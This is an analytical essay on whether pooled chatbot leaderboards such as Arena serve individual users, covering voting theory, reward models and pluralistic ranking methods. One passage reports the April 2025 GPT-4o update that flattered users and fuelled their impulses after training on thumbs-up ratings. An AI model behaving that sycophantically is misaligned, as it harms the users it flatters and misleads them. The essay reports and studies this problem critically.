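The reductions look substantial but may partly reflect luck, because Gârbacea and colleagues used the same 18 people to choose a network design and to test it. They tried many designs and reported the lowest error. With so few people, some designs will do well by chance, and choosing the best one favors those designs. The risk is high when a network has 778 inputs and only 97 examples to learn from. A fair test would need people whose data weren't used to choose the design.

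The baseline is also easy to beat without personalization. It uses the mean as its guess for everyone, but when the score is the average distance from the right answer, the best single guess is the median. A few extreme ratings pull the mean towards them, which makes it a worse guess for everybody else. A network could improve on the baseline by predicting something near the median for all 18 people.

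The Bradley-Terry ratings seem to contain extreme values. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the baseline's error would be about 0.80 standard deviations. It was 0.510, as we would expect if most ratings were close together and a few extreme ones inflated the standard deviation. This fits the explanation that models that never lost or never won received unbounded scores, although with 18 people the low error could also be due to chance.

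A simple check would be to give each of the 18 people somebody else's topic and style profile. If the error stayed at 0.450, the network would not be using anything specific to the person. If it rose back to the baseline's level, the profiles would carry information about the person, which would be good evidence that at least some of the variation between personal rankings is stable.

Gârbacea and colleagues propose that leaderboards could publish separate rankings for different types of user, such as people who ask technical questions in formal language. Their results don't rule this out. Separate rankings might work even if all users had the same tastes, since people who ask technical questions would benefit from a ranking based on technical questions.

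### When a person's own votes beat the pooled figure

Even if users' tastes differ a lot, the pooled ranking may match a user's preferences better than a ranking based on that user's own votes when they have cast only a few. A few votes give a very noisy estimate of one user's preferences, while the pooled ranking is a very precise estimate of the average user's. Which ranking is more accurate for a given user depends on how much users differ and how many votes that user has cast.

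For any two models, A and B, each person has a personal win rate, the share of comparisons in which they would choose A if they kept voting on their own prompts forever. If these rates average 0.60 across people, with a standard deviation of 0.15 and a roughly bell-shaped distribution, about a quarter of people prefer B.

If we guess 0.60 for everyone, the average squared error is the variance of the personal rates, 0.15² = 0.0225. If we instead use the share of a person's own *k* votes that went to A, the average squared error is the average of p(1 - p), divided by k. That average is 0.60 - 0.60² - 0.0225 = 0.2175. The two errors are equal when

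k = 0.2175/0.0225 ≈ 9.7

It therefore takes about ten votes on this pair before a person's own record is a better estimate than the pooled figure.

A weighted average of the person's own record and the pooled figure is more accurate than either alone, because their errors are unrelated. The pooled figure is off because the person differs from the average, and the person's own record is off because of luck in their votes. With k votes from the person, the best weight on their own record is k/(k + 9.7), and the pooled figure gets the rest. The average squared error is then 0.2175/(k + 9.7), which is always smaller than 0.0225 for the pooled figure and 0.2175/k for the person's own record.

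| Own votes on the pair | Typical error, pooled figure | Typical error, own votes | Typical error, weighted average | Weight on own votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 points | 46.6 points | 14.3 points | 9% |
| 3 | 15.0 points | 26.9 points | 13.1 points | 24% |
| 10 | 15.0 points | 14.7 points | 10.5 points | 51% |
| 30 | 15.0 points | 8.5 points | 7.4 points | 76% |
| 100 | 15.0 points | 4.7 points | 4.5 points | 91% |

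The errors are in percentage points. If someone chose A in three of ten comparisons, A's observed win rate for that person is 30%, but the weighted average estimates their personal win rate for A at about 45%. They should probably still use B, though the case for it is much weaker than the 30% suggests.

A user needs fewer votes to choose between two models than to estimate a win rate, because they only need to know which model they prefer more often. If personal win rates follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for percentages, people who follow the crowd and use A would get the answer they prefer 60% of the time. Those who follow the majority of their own votes would get it 59% of the time with three votes and 60% with five. Combining ten of their own votes with the pooled figure would raise this to 62%, and knowing their personal win rate exactly would raise it to 65%.

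Knowing each person's preference between A and B would therefore increase how often people get the answer they prefer by at most 5 percentage points on average, even though a quarter of people prefer B, which loses the pooled vote. Many of them prefer B only slightly, but the gain is much larger for the few with strong preferences. Someone who would choose B 80% of the time gets the answer they prefer four times as often by switching from A to B.

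All of this assumes that personal win rates have a standard deviation of 0.15 once noise is removed, but Gârbacea and colleagues don't report the actual value. A person's own record would need 95 votes to match the pooled figure if the standard deviation were 0.05, and only two if it were 0.30. Arena could estimate the standard deviation from people who have voted on the same pair several times.

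The 115 voters had far fewer votes than they needed for individual rankings. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so 59 votes come to about one for every three pairs. The Bradley-Terry model can partly make up for this by using results against other opponents, but a ranking based on one person's votes alone still leaves out the other 33,000 votes. A simple way to use both would be to start each person's Elo ratings at the pooled scores instead of at 1000. The ratings would then stay near the pooled order until the person's votes moved them.

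A user who has narrowed the choice to two models has only one pair to test. At a standard deviation of 0.15, they would learn about as much from ten blind comparisons on their own prompts as from the whole leaderboard.

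## Whether the majority's choice serves the people who use it

Few users will run ten blind comparisons before choosing a model. Most will pick one near the top of a leaderboard, and there is a sensible argument for doing that:

1. When someone votes for an answer, that answer serves them better than the other one.
2. The people who use language models are like the people who vote.
3. Every vote should count the same.
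4. So the model that wins the most votes is the best choice for a user about whom we know nothing else.

When there are only two models to choose from, a user who is no different from a randomly chosen voter will get the better answer more often from the winner. But this argument only applies to a user we know nothing about. Users know their own language, age and line of work, and HUMAINE suggests that age, at least, affects which model people prefer.

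### Whether a vote shows what serves the voter

When an answer only needs to please the person who asked for it, that person is the best judge of it. If someone asks for a birthday poem, the better poem for them is the one they prefer. A vote is weaker evidence when the quality of an answer only becomes clear later. Someone who asks for help with a tax return may vote for the clearer explanation and find out months later that the sum was wrong. Arena's voters also seem to miss factual errors that experts catch.

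People may also approve of answers that are bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this probably made things worse, because such ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. Its tests before launch looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company began withdrawing it three days later and has since called the launch "the wrong call". In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,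 OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It had changed several things at once, and neither account shows how many of the people who liked the update were worse off for it. But an Arena vote is also short-term feedback, and it could favour a flattering model for the same reason.

### Who votes, and how often

Arena's founders expected to attract mainly enthusiasts, which is harmless if enthusiasts want the same things as everyone else. Suppose enthusiasts prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, and other people prefer A 40% of the time. If enthusiasts cast 80% of the votes, A wins 56% of them and ranks above B. But if enthusiasts make up only 20% of users, a random user would prefer A's answer 44% of the time. Collecting more votes from the same mix of people would not correct the ranking.

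Counting every vote equally has a well-known defence. *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (Goodin and List, 2004) starts from Kenneth May's theorem that majority rule is the only way of deciding between two options that meets four appealing conditions. Roughly, it gives a result for any set of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one extra vote break a tie.

May's theorem assumes each person votes once, but Arena's voters can vote as often as they like, so a few very active ones count for much more than the rest. May's conditions also use only the direction of each vote. If we knew that one person hardly cared which answer they got and another cared a great deal, it would be less obvious that their votes should count the same.

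### Majorities on length, format and tone

People who agree about one feature of an answer may disagree about another. Suppose answers differ in just three ways: they are long or short, a list or prose, and warm or plain. We can label each answer with three letters, using Y for long, list and warm, and N for short, prose and plain, so YYN is a long list in a plain tone. We assume for now that users care equally about all three features.

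Suppose three users have the ideal answers YYN, YNY and NYY, where the letters show whether they want a long answer, a list and a warm tone. Two of the three want each feature, so a developer who follows the majority on each one will produce YYY. That answer matches every user on two features out of three, and though it is nobody's ideal, no other answer does better on average. YYN would match the first user on all three features but the others on only one each, for a total of five matches against six for YYY. YYY would also beat each user's ideal by two votes to one in a direct vote, so it is a good compromise if all three have to share one answer.

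With other users, the same procedure works badly.

| User's ideal | Length | Format | Tone | Features that YNY gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YYN | long | list | plain | 1 of 3 |
| NNN | short | prose | plain | 1 of 3 |
| NYY | short | list | warm | 1 of 3 |
| YNY | long | prose | warm | 3 of 3 |
| YNY | long | prose | warm | 3 of 3 |

Three of the five users want a long answer, three want prose, and three want a warm tone, so the majority's answer is YNY (long, warm prose). But three of the five users disagree with that answer on two of the three features. They would prefer NYN, a short list in a plain tone, to the majority's answer, even though NYN goes against the majority on every feature.

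The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe described this problem in *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will* (1976). *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) defines Anscombe's paradox as a case in which more than half the voters disagree with the majority's decision on more than half the topics.

Arena's voters judge whole answers, so the paradox does not carry over directly to its ranking. Suppose eight models each write a different one of the eight possible kinds of answer, and Arena pairs them equally often. The five users vote for whichever answer has more of the features they want, and ties count as half a win. NYN then beats YNY by three votes to two, but loses to each of the other six by the same margin and wins only 43% of its comparisons.

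YNY, YYY, YNN and NNY all win 57%, so the leaderboard would show no difference between YNY and YYY. Yet YNY suits two people perfectly and three badly, while YYY matches four people's preferences on two features and the fifth person's on none.

#### How many users the majority can fail

Following the majority on each feature always gives at least one user what they want on at least half the features. With *n* users and *k* features, there are *nk* pairs of a user and a feature. The majority's choice suits at least *n*/2 users on each feature, so it satisfies at least *nk*/2 pairs in total. If every user got what they wanted on fewer than half the features, the total would be below *nk*/2, which is impossible.

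An answer that follows the majority on every feature can still fail most users, meaning that it matches their preferences on fewer than half of the features. With three features, it matches the users it fails on at most one feature and everyone else on at most three. Each majority choice suits at least half of users, so the average number of matches is at least one and a half, and the answer can fail no more than 75% of users. For any odd number of features *k*, the limit is *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 90% for nine features.

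The paradox also requires fairly close votes. Wagner (1983), in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths*, showed that it can't occur if the majorities average at least 75%. At an average of 75%, users don't get their preference in a quarter of the user-feature pairs. The paradox requires more than a quarter, because more than half the users must lose on more than half the features. In the example, each majority was only 60%.

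Broad agreement between people can also prevent the paradox. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) cites a result by Laffond and Lainé that rules it out if every pair of voters disagrees on less than about 41% of the issues. In the example, any two users with different ideals disagree on two of the three features, which is above that limit.

All of this assumes that every feature matters equally. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) points out that voters rarely think so and often disagree about which issues matter most. Say the three users who want YYN, YNY and NYY each care three times as much about the feature on which the other two outvote them as about either of the others. The first then cares most about a plain tone, the second about prose, and the third about brevity. YYY is now worth 2 points out of 5 to each of them and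 NNN is worth 3, so all three prefer the answer that goes against the majority on every feature.

A developer who asked separately about length, format and tone would not learn that all three voters prefer NNN to the other answer. A vote between the two whole answers would show this, which is an advantage of Arena's method.

### Strong and weak preferences

Even a vote between whole answers doesn't show how strongly each user prefers one. Suppose 51% of users get 1 more unit of benefit from model A than from model B, and 49% get 10 more units from B than from A. If people always vote for the model they prefer, A wins with 51% of the vote. But the average benefit per user would be 4.39 units higher if everyone used B instead of A (0.49 × 10 - 0.51 × 1).

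Voting mistakes can improve the result, because people who are nearly indifferent probably make more of them than people with strong preferences. The small repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also suggested this pattern. Suppose 51% of people prefer A by one unit of benefit and the other 49% strongly prefer B. If votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula and a unit of benefit is a difference of 1 in strength, the people who prefer A vote for it 73% of the time, while those who prefer B almost always vote for B. A's share drops to 0.51 × 0.73, or 37%, and B wins with 63%.

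This only works if people with weak preferences make enough mistakes. In this example, once the people who prefer A vote for it more than 98% of the time, A takes the lead again, even though it is the worse model. Weak preferences don't have to produce erratic votes, since a person can care very little about a difference between two answers and still notice it every time.

Adding up benefits also requires a unit that means the same thing for different people. Minutes saved would roughly qualify, but it is much harder to say whether one person's satisfaction is ten times another's.

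### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's votes but is missing from the data, such as who the voter is, what they want the answer for, and what standard they judge it by.

In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' votes. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less often. Most users gain slightly, while poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

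That case is hypothetical, but Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of pooling on real votes. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, annotators chose the more helpful answer in one part and the less harmful answer in the other. The researchers trained a reward model on each part and a third on both. They tested all three on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer and on ordinary requests for help.

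| Votes used for training | Scores the harmful answer higher | Picks the answer people found more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model is a compromise that doesn't match the preferences in either set of votes. A developer who mainly wanted to avoid harmful answers would have gotten a better result on that test with half the data.

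#### What the pooled ranking puts in order

When voters differ, a single strength score per model can't describe all their preferences, but the Bradley-Terry calculation still returns a ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if every pair of models appears equally often, this ranking follows the *Borda count*, which here is a model's average win rate against the other models. Arena's vote weighting is meant to make up for unequal pairings.

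The proof uses the fact that the best-fitting strengths make each model's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. Otherwise, raising or lowering that model's strength would improve the fit.

If model A's calculated strength is no higher than model B's, the formula predicts that A will do no better than B against any third model and will win at most half of its comparisons with B. A's predicted total of wins is then no higher than B's. Since the predicted totals match the actual ones, A can have more wins than B only if its strength is higher. The proof doesn't assume that voters agree with each other.

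The Borda count, which ranks models by average win rate, can put a model first even though most people prefer another one. Suppose 60% of users rank three models in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% to 40%, so its average win rate is 60%. B wins 40% of the time against A and 100% of the time against C, so it averages 70% and comes first. Without C, A would come first, even though nobody had changed their mind about A or B.

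B may well be the better choice for this population, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. The Borda count partly reflects how strongly people prefer one model to the other by counting how many models each person ranks between the two. The measure is crude, since a drop of one place could mean a barely noticeable difference or a useless answer. A low-income student can't rank an answer about Pell Grants higher than first, however much the information is worth.

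Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled order matches the order of average benefit if the benefit people get from each model varies randomly around that model's average, independently for each model and with the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for all of them. A model whose style some people love and others can't stand would break this condition.

The Borda count also gives people a reason to vote dishonestly. If the 60% who prefer A voted for C over B, B's average would fall from 70% to 40% and A would come first. Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, which makes this difficult unless a voter recognizes a model from its style.

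### How much worse the winner can be

Gölz and colleagues measure how much utility people could lose when a voting rule picks the model. They define *distortion* as the average utility of the best model divided by the average utility of the model the rule picks, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 means the rule always finds the best model. When they apply this to Arena, they average over random prompts as well as random users.

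They use the same voting model as in their proof about single votes, in which a higher β means more reliable votes. Voters are a random sample of users, the pairs they judge are random too, and the number of votes is unlimited. The bounds depend on the quantity

D(β) = (β/2) × (1 + exp(-β))/(1 - exp(-β))

If each person votes once, no rule can guarantee a distortion below D(β) when there are many models. A pooled Bradley-Terry ranking has a distortion of at most D(β)².

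| β | Votes for a model that is better by 1 | D(β) | D(β)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

At β = 1, the top-ranked model gives people at least 85% of the average utility they would get from the best one. At β = 10, the guarantee is only 4%. In the worst case, the ratio of the best model's average utility to the top-ranked model's may be smaller than D(β)², but Gölz and colleagues prove that for large β it is at least about β.

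D(β) compares how much a vote shifts per unit of utility when the difference in utility is small with how much it shifts when the difference is a full unit. When β is large, even a small difference makes someone vote almost consistently, so a larger one adds little. People with mild preferences then have nearly as much influence as people with strong ones. The factor appears twice in the bound for the pooled ranking because the ranking scores both the winner and the model that should have won by their results against other models.

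These worst cases require unusual populations. At β = 5, suppose 11% of users get a utility of 1 from model A and nothing from any other model, while the other 89% get nothing from A and 0.05 from every other model. Votes between A and any other model then split almost exactly 50-50. A's average utility is 2.5 times as high as the others', but the averages are only 0.11 and 0.04.

A smaller ratio can hide a larger loss. If the majority got 0.5 from the other models instead of 0.05, the votes would split evenly with 46% of users favouring A. A would then average 0.46 and the other models 0.27, so A would be only 1.7 times as good on average, but the difference would be 0.19.

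Gölz and colleagues warn that the distortion has no upper limit for some ways of choosing which pairs to show, and note that Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often. Arena's weighting should remove much of this danger, but it can't make up for pairs that almost nobody has judged.

The losses were much smaller in a study of real tastes. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) simulated one vote per person from people's ratings of four coffees, then used ratings they had set aside to check how much people would like the coffee they got. When a method learned one mix of coffees for everyone, the best fixed mix for the worst-served group would have given that group 1.28 times the utility it got. A method that used group membership reduced this ratio to 1.08. Arena uses a different method from the one that produced the 1.28,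 and people may differ more about chatbots than about coffees, but 1.28 is far below the worst cases in the table.

Distortion compares the winner only with the best single choice for everyone, so it misses what users could gain from getting different answers. Brodkey and colleagues give an example in which half of users get a utility of 1 from one answer and 0 from another, and the other half get the reverse. Either answer gives an average of 0.5, so a rule that picks one of them has a perfect distortion of 1. Giving each user the answer they prefer would double the average.

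### Lukewarm coffee

A model trained on pooled votes may suit nobody. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two annotators, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes it hot. For each comparison, the simulation picked one annotator at random, offered two coffees at random temperatures, and recorded the choice but not who made it. A model fitted to these choices as if they came from one annotator learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator likes.

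Dumoulin and colleagues put coffee temperature on a scale from -10 to 10, with two annotators' favourites centred on -2.5 and 2.5. In a simplified version of their example, both annotators always choose the coffee closer to their favourite, and each casts half the votes. A lukewarm coffee at 0 beats 75% of other temperatures for both of them. A hot coffee at 2.5 beats all other temperatures for one annotator and half of them for the other, so it also averages 75%. The pooled win rate is therefore the same for a coffee that one person loves and a coffee that both only tolerate.

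The researchers found the same effect in text. They simulated one annotator who liked short sentences and another who liked long ones, and trained a language model on their combined choices on 32,768 pairs. The model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than they appeared in the text either annotator preferred. When the researchers replaced the two annotators with one who liked both short and long sentences but not medium ones, the model learned to write both.

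So it matters whether two tastes belong to one person or to two, and unlabelled votes may not be enough to tell which. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two coffee drinkers without labels, but the same approach failed on the sentences.

A leaderboard only ranks the models that laboratories submit, but laboratories may train on the pooled votes or release only the variants that win them. Someone who likes very short answers could then find that few leading models write them by default, even if many other people share that taste.

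### The case for the majority's choice

Defenders of pooled rankings can reply that most people are competent to judge an answer and a crowd is more reliable than any of its members. Condorcet's jury theorem makes this precise for questions where one answer is objectively better. If 101 voters each independently have a 60% chance of recognizing the better answer, the majority will pick it about 98% of the time. Someone who mainly wants correct answers therefore has good reason to trust the crowd over their own impression.

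Condorcet's jury theorem works in reverse when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If a confident but false answer has a 60% chance of fooling each of 101 voters independently, the majority will choose it about 98% of the time. Flattery could have a similar effect. The case for trusting the majority is strongest when most users can spot the error, such as code that won't run or an answer that ignores half the question.

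A compromise can also be the right choice for people who want different things. A school that buys one chatbot for all its pupils, or a company that sets a default, has to choose for everyone. OpenAI noted that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and that "a single default can't capture every preference". For users who want YYN, YNY and NYY, a default of YYY is better on average than any one user's ideal, and it is fairer because it suits them all equally.

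There are good reasons not to let intensity decide everything. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. For example, a few users might feel strongly that a chatbot should confirm a conspiracy theory. A site that gave more weight to people who said they cared more would also reward exaggeration. When preferences are about equally strong on both sides, the option most people prefer is also the best on average.

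These replies are more convincing for a shared choice than for a personal one. Someone choosing a model for their own use doesn't need to compromise with other users, and can often change the features they dislike. A user who wants YYN can ask a model that writes YYY to drop the warm tone. The best model for that user is the one that gives the best answers under that instruction, which votes on default answers don't measure directly.

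## Rankings that represent more than the majority

Instructions can't fix everything a user dislikes about a model, so some users will still need a different one. If most people don't share their taste, that model may be far down the pooled ranking. A minority preference is a stable preference held by too few users to change the pooled order. Researchers have proposed showing such preferences through a list that covers several tastes, a mix of models, a small set of rankings, or a separate result for each prompt or person.

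### A list that covers every large group

Many people use a leaderboard as a shortlist. They might try the top three models and keep the one they like best, so they need at least one of the three to suit them. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows that the top of a pooled ranking can fail to include such a model without any sign of this in the win rates.

In their example, 60% of users rank six models A, B, C, D, E, F, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. The pooled top three is A, B and C, which the 40% like least. They then construct a second population in which users split 60 to 40 on every pair of models, in the same direction as before, but everyone's favourite is A, B or C. The pooled top three is still A, B and C, but this time it suits everyone.

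In both populations, F gets 40% of the votes against each of A, B and C. The same people cast all of those votes in the first population, while nobody in the second prefers F to all three. Telling the two populations apart requires linking each vote to the person who cast it.

Haghtalab and colleagues borrow a test called *local stability* from research on electing committees. A list of k models is locally stable if, for every model left off it, no more than 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. In the first population, the list of A, B and C is unstable because 40% of users prefer F to all three, and the limit for a list of three is a third. A ranking passes the test if its top k models form a locally stable list for every k.

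The smaller a group is, the lower its favourite may appear in a stable ranking. If 30% of users share a favourite, it must be in the top four, because 30% exceeds the 25% limit for a list of four. If 5% share a favourite, it might not appear until 21st place.

#### How the algorithm fills the list

The algorithm chooses k models in rounds. The first round fills half the places, the second a quarter, and so on. Each round considers only the users whom earlier rounds left unsatisfied. The algorithm finds a suitable lottery over sets of models, then keeps the set from it that leaves the fewest of these users unsatisfied. A user counts as satisfied if, at least a quarter of the time, they consider the best model in the chosen set at least as good as the best model in a randomly drawn set.

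This rule limits how many people the finished list can fail. Some set in the lottery always satisfies about three-quarters of the remaining users, so at most a quarter go on to the next round. In a round that fills m places, for any one excluded model, at most 4/m of that round's users can be satisfied by this rule and still prefer that model to the whole set. The first round fills k/2 places, so its limit is 8/k of all users. The second fills k/4 places, so its limit is 16/k of that round's users, who are at most a quarter of all users, which makes 4/k of all users. The later rounds add 2/k, 1/k and so on, for a total of 16/k.

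To turn sets into a ranking, Haghtalab and colleagues choose sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on models and list them in order, leaving out repeats. This raises the limit to 64/k, which is above 100% for any list shorter than 64 models, so the proof guarantees nothing about the part of a leaderboard that people read. They also describe a simpler method that adds one model at a time, each chosen for users whom the earlier ones don't represent well. It has no comparable proof, but it did slightly better in their tests.

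#### The simulation on Arena data

The algorithm has to choose which pairs to show each person based on their earlier votes, so Haghtalab and colleagues couldn't run it on votes that Arena had already collected. They simulated voters instead. They ranked the top 20 models in Arena's 2025 release separately for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. Each simulated voter belonged to one category, and their ranking was a random variation on that category's ranking.

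The tests let users vary from their category's ranking by three different amounts. With low variation, the pooled Bradley-Terry ranking was unstable for the top four and top five. With moderate variation, it was unstable only for the top five. With high variation, no large group agreed on anything, and the pooled ranking was stable. Both new methods were stable at every list length and level of variation.

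The pooled ranking's failure looks less serious because the favourite it left out is a preview of the model it ranks first. The March 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is the top model in two categories, which make up 30% of the simulated users. The pooled ranking puts the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro first and the preview sixth. At the lowest level of variation, 90% of a category's users keep its top model as their favourite, so about 27% of all users prefer the preview to every model in the top four or five, above the limits of 25% and 20% respectively. No other excluded model comes close to these limits.

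The neglected minority therefore prefers an earlier version of the winning model. In Haghtalab and colleagues' sample ranking for the one-at-a-time method at this level, the finished model and its preview take the first two places. This ranking satisfies the rule but is little help to someone who dislikes Gemini.

The simulated users also differ only because their prompts fall into different categories, so the result is about tasks more than tastes.

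#### Votes per person, and noise

In one run of the simulation, the stacking method used a median of 24 votes from each of 39,080 people, with a maximum of 95. The one-at-a-time method used a median of 5 votes from each of 74,150 people, with a maximum of 45. Arena's early voters cast 2.7 votes on average.

A bigger problem is that the simulated voters never contradict themselves, as real voters do. Such contradictions would make a neglected group look smaller than it is. Suppose each user votes once on F against each of A, B and C, and picks against their usual preference 20% of the time. Only 51% (0.8³) of the 40% who prefer F to all three would choose it every time, along with fewer than 1% of everyone else. The check would count only 21% of users as preferring F to the whole list, so the unstable list would pass. More votes per person would help but add to the cost. Haghtalab and colleagues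 acknowledge that a person's preference may depend on the prompt and on chance differences between a model's answers, and leave this for future work.

A stable list also changes what a high place means. If F moved up to second place in the first population, 60% of users would find their least favourite model there. The list works for people who try several models, but someone who takes the second model because the first is too expensive could be worse off than with the pooled ranking.

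### A mix of models with a guarantee for each group

Khalaf and colleagues, who found the apparent reversals between languages in Arena's votes, propose publishing a mix of models instead of an order. Their method starts from a table of margins. If model *i* won w_ij comparisons with model *j* and lost w_ji, its margin is

M_ij = (w_ij - w_ji)/(w_ij + w_ji)

A margin of 0 means an even split, and +0.2 means a win rate of 60%.

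A *lottery* gives each model a probability of being picked, and a *maximal lottery* is one that no model beats more than half the time on the pooled votes. If one model beats all the others, the maximal lottery always picks it. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, the lottery picks each a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, it doesn't assume that the models have a consistent order.

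But a maximal lottery based on pooled votes can still neglect a group. A *robust lottery* uses a separate table of margins for each group. Each mix of models has a lowest win rate across all groups and opposing models, and the robust lottery is the mix for which that rate is highest. This guaranteed win rate can't be above 50%, because the opponent could always be the same mix.

Suppose there are two models and two groups. Model 1 has a margin over model 2 of +0.6 in group 1 and -0.2 in group 2, or win rates of 80% and 40%. If everyone gets model 1, the lowest win rate is 40%, in group 2 against model 2. If everyone instead gets model 1 with probability p and model 2 otherwise, the worst margin is -0.6(1 - p) in group 1, against model 1, and -0.2p in group 2, against model 2. Both equal -0.15 at p = 0.75, so the lowest win rate rises to 42.5%.

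| Who gets which model | Group 1 gets the answer it prefers | Group 2 gets the answer it prefers | Guaranteed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets model 1 | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Everyone gets the 75/25 mix | 65% | 45% | 42.5% |
| Each group gets its favourite | 80% | 60% | 50% |

The mix raises the guarantee by 2.5 percentage points. Compared with giving everyone model 1, it gives group 2 its preferred answer 5 points more often and group 1 its preferred answer 15 points less often. Letting each group use its own favourite is better for group 2 than the mix and leaves group 1 no worse off than giving everyone model 1. A lottery makes sense when a service has to treat everyone alike or can't tell which group a user belongs to. Someone who knows their group is better served by that group's favourite.

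#### Results for languages and ethnic groups

On Arena's 2025 votes in English, Polish, Russian and Chinese, the ordinary maximal lottery always picked Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the fully robust lottery spread its choices over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. The publisher can choose a setting between the two to decide how far to protect small groups. As Khalaf and colleagues increased the protection, results on held-out votes improved for the worst-served language and worsened modestly for the best-served ones. They found the same pattern for ethnic groups in HUMAINE.

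The robust lottery's results also held up better on votes that had been set aside. The ordinary maximal lottery's overall win rate was about 6 percentage points lower on those votes than on the votes used to choose it. For the fully robust lottery, the drop was about 2 points.

The method has two practical advantages. A publisher can limit the average price, which matters because Claude Opus 4 cost $15 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25. And a laboratory can't reduce other models' share of the lottery by submitting extra versions of its own model that do no better than the original against any opponent.

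#### Which groups, and how many votes in each

The main objection is that the guarantee covers only the groups the publisher has chosen. A lottery that protects Polish speakers may do nothing for older people or programmers. The publisher could add groups, but an extra group can never raise the guarantee and will often lower it, because the lottery then has one more set of preferences to satisfy. At the fully robust setting, a group with 1% of users counts as much as one with 70%.

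Small groups also have few votes, about ten per pair of models in Chinese, so the worst margin in any group may be extreme only by chance. Khalaf and colleagues prove a limit on the error from misjudging group sizes, but their proof assumes the margins within each group are known. The smaller drop on new votes is more reassuring than this proof.

Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that a lottery isn't a leaderboard. For example, a user who reads that DeepSeek R1 has a 20% share doesn't learn whether it suits them. The set of models in the lottery is more useful to them, because they can try those models themselves.

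### A few rankings instead of one

Moondra and colleagues, who reported that 72% of decided votes on Arena cancel out, suggest publishing a small *portfolio* of rankings. They first fitted 389 Bradley-Terry rankings to the 2025 votes. One ranking used all the votes, and each of the others used a group of at least 50 votes defined by language, language family, task or a combination, such as creative writing in Portuguese.

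A ranking *covers* a vote if it gave the winner at least a certain probability of winning. At a threshold of 70%, for example, a ranking covers a vote for A over B if it gave A at least a 70% chance of winning. A portfolio covers a vote if any of its rankings does.

Moondra and colleagues used two methods to look for the smallest portfolio that covers 95% of decided votes. The greedy method repeatedly adds the ranking that covers the most votes not yet covered. The other treats the choice of rankings as an optimization problem and solves it approximately.

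| Probability the ranking must give the winner | Rankings needed, greedy method | Rankings needed, optimization |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 3 | 3 |
| 50% | 5 | 4 |
| 60% | 5 | 4 |
| 70% | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | 6 | 7 |
| 95% | 7 | 7 |

At a threshold of 65%, five rankings cover 96% of votes, while the single pooled ranking covers 21%. Moondra and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of users fall into one of five "preference clusters".

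#### Why high coverage is easy to get

The coverage rule makes this conclusion much weaker than it sounds. A vote counts as covered if one ranking in the portfolio predicted it, even if all the others confidently predicted the opposite. Any ranking and its reverse would together put the winner above the loser in every vote. With five random rankings, the chance that at least one agrees with a given vote is 31 in 32, or 97%. If those rankings had wide enough gaps between models, they would cover 97% of votes at any threshold in the table, so the portfolio's 96% is no better than chance could achieve.

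The pooled ranking can't reach high coverage because its predictions are cautious, which is appropriate when votes are close. If A wins 55% of its comparisons with B, an accurate ranking gives A a 55% chance of winning each one, so it covers none of those votes at a threshold of 65%.

Rankings fitted to small groups have much wider gaps between models' scores. To cover a vote at 95%, a ranking must put the winner about 510 points above the loser on Arena's scale, which is more than the 401 points that the whole 2023 leaderboard of 20 models spanned. In a group of 50 votes on 52 models, each model appears about twice on average, and the Bradley-Terry formula can give an unbounded score to a model that never loses. This could explain many of the wide gaps in the small groups.

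#### The role of language

Moondra and colleagues argue that language drives the disagreement. Rankings fitted to one language or language family have much wider gaps between models than the pooled ranking, and they fit their own group's votes much better. Rankings fitted to one task do hardly any better than the pooled one. As a check, they fitted rankings to random groups of votes and to votes from single hours, which had narrower gaps than the language rankings.

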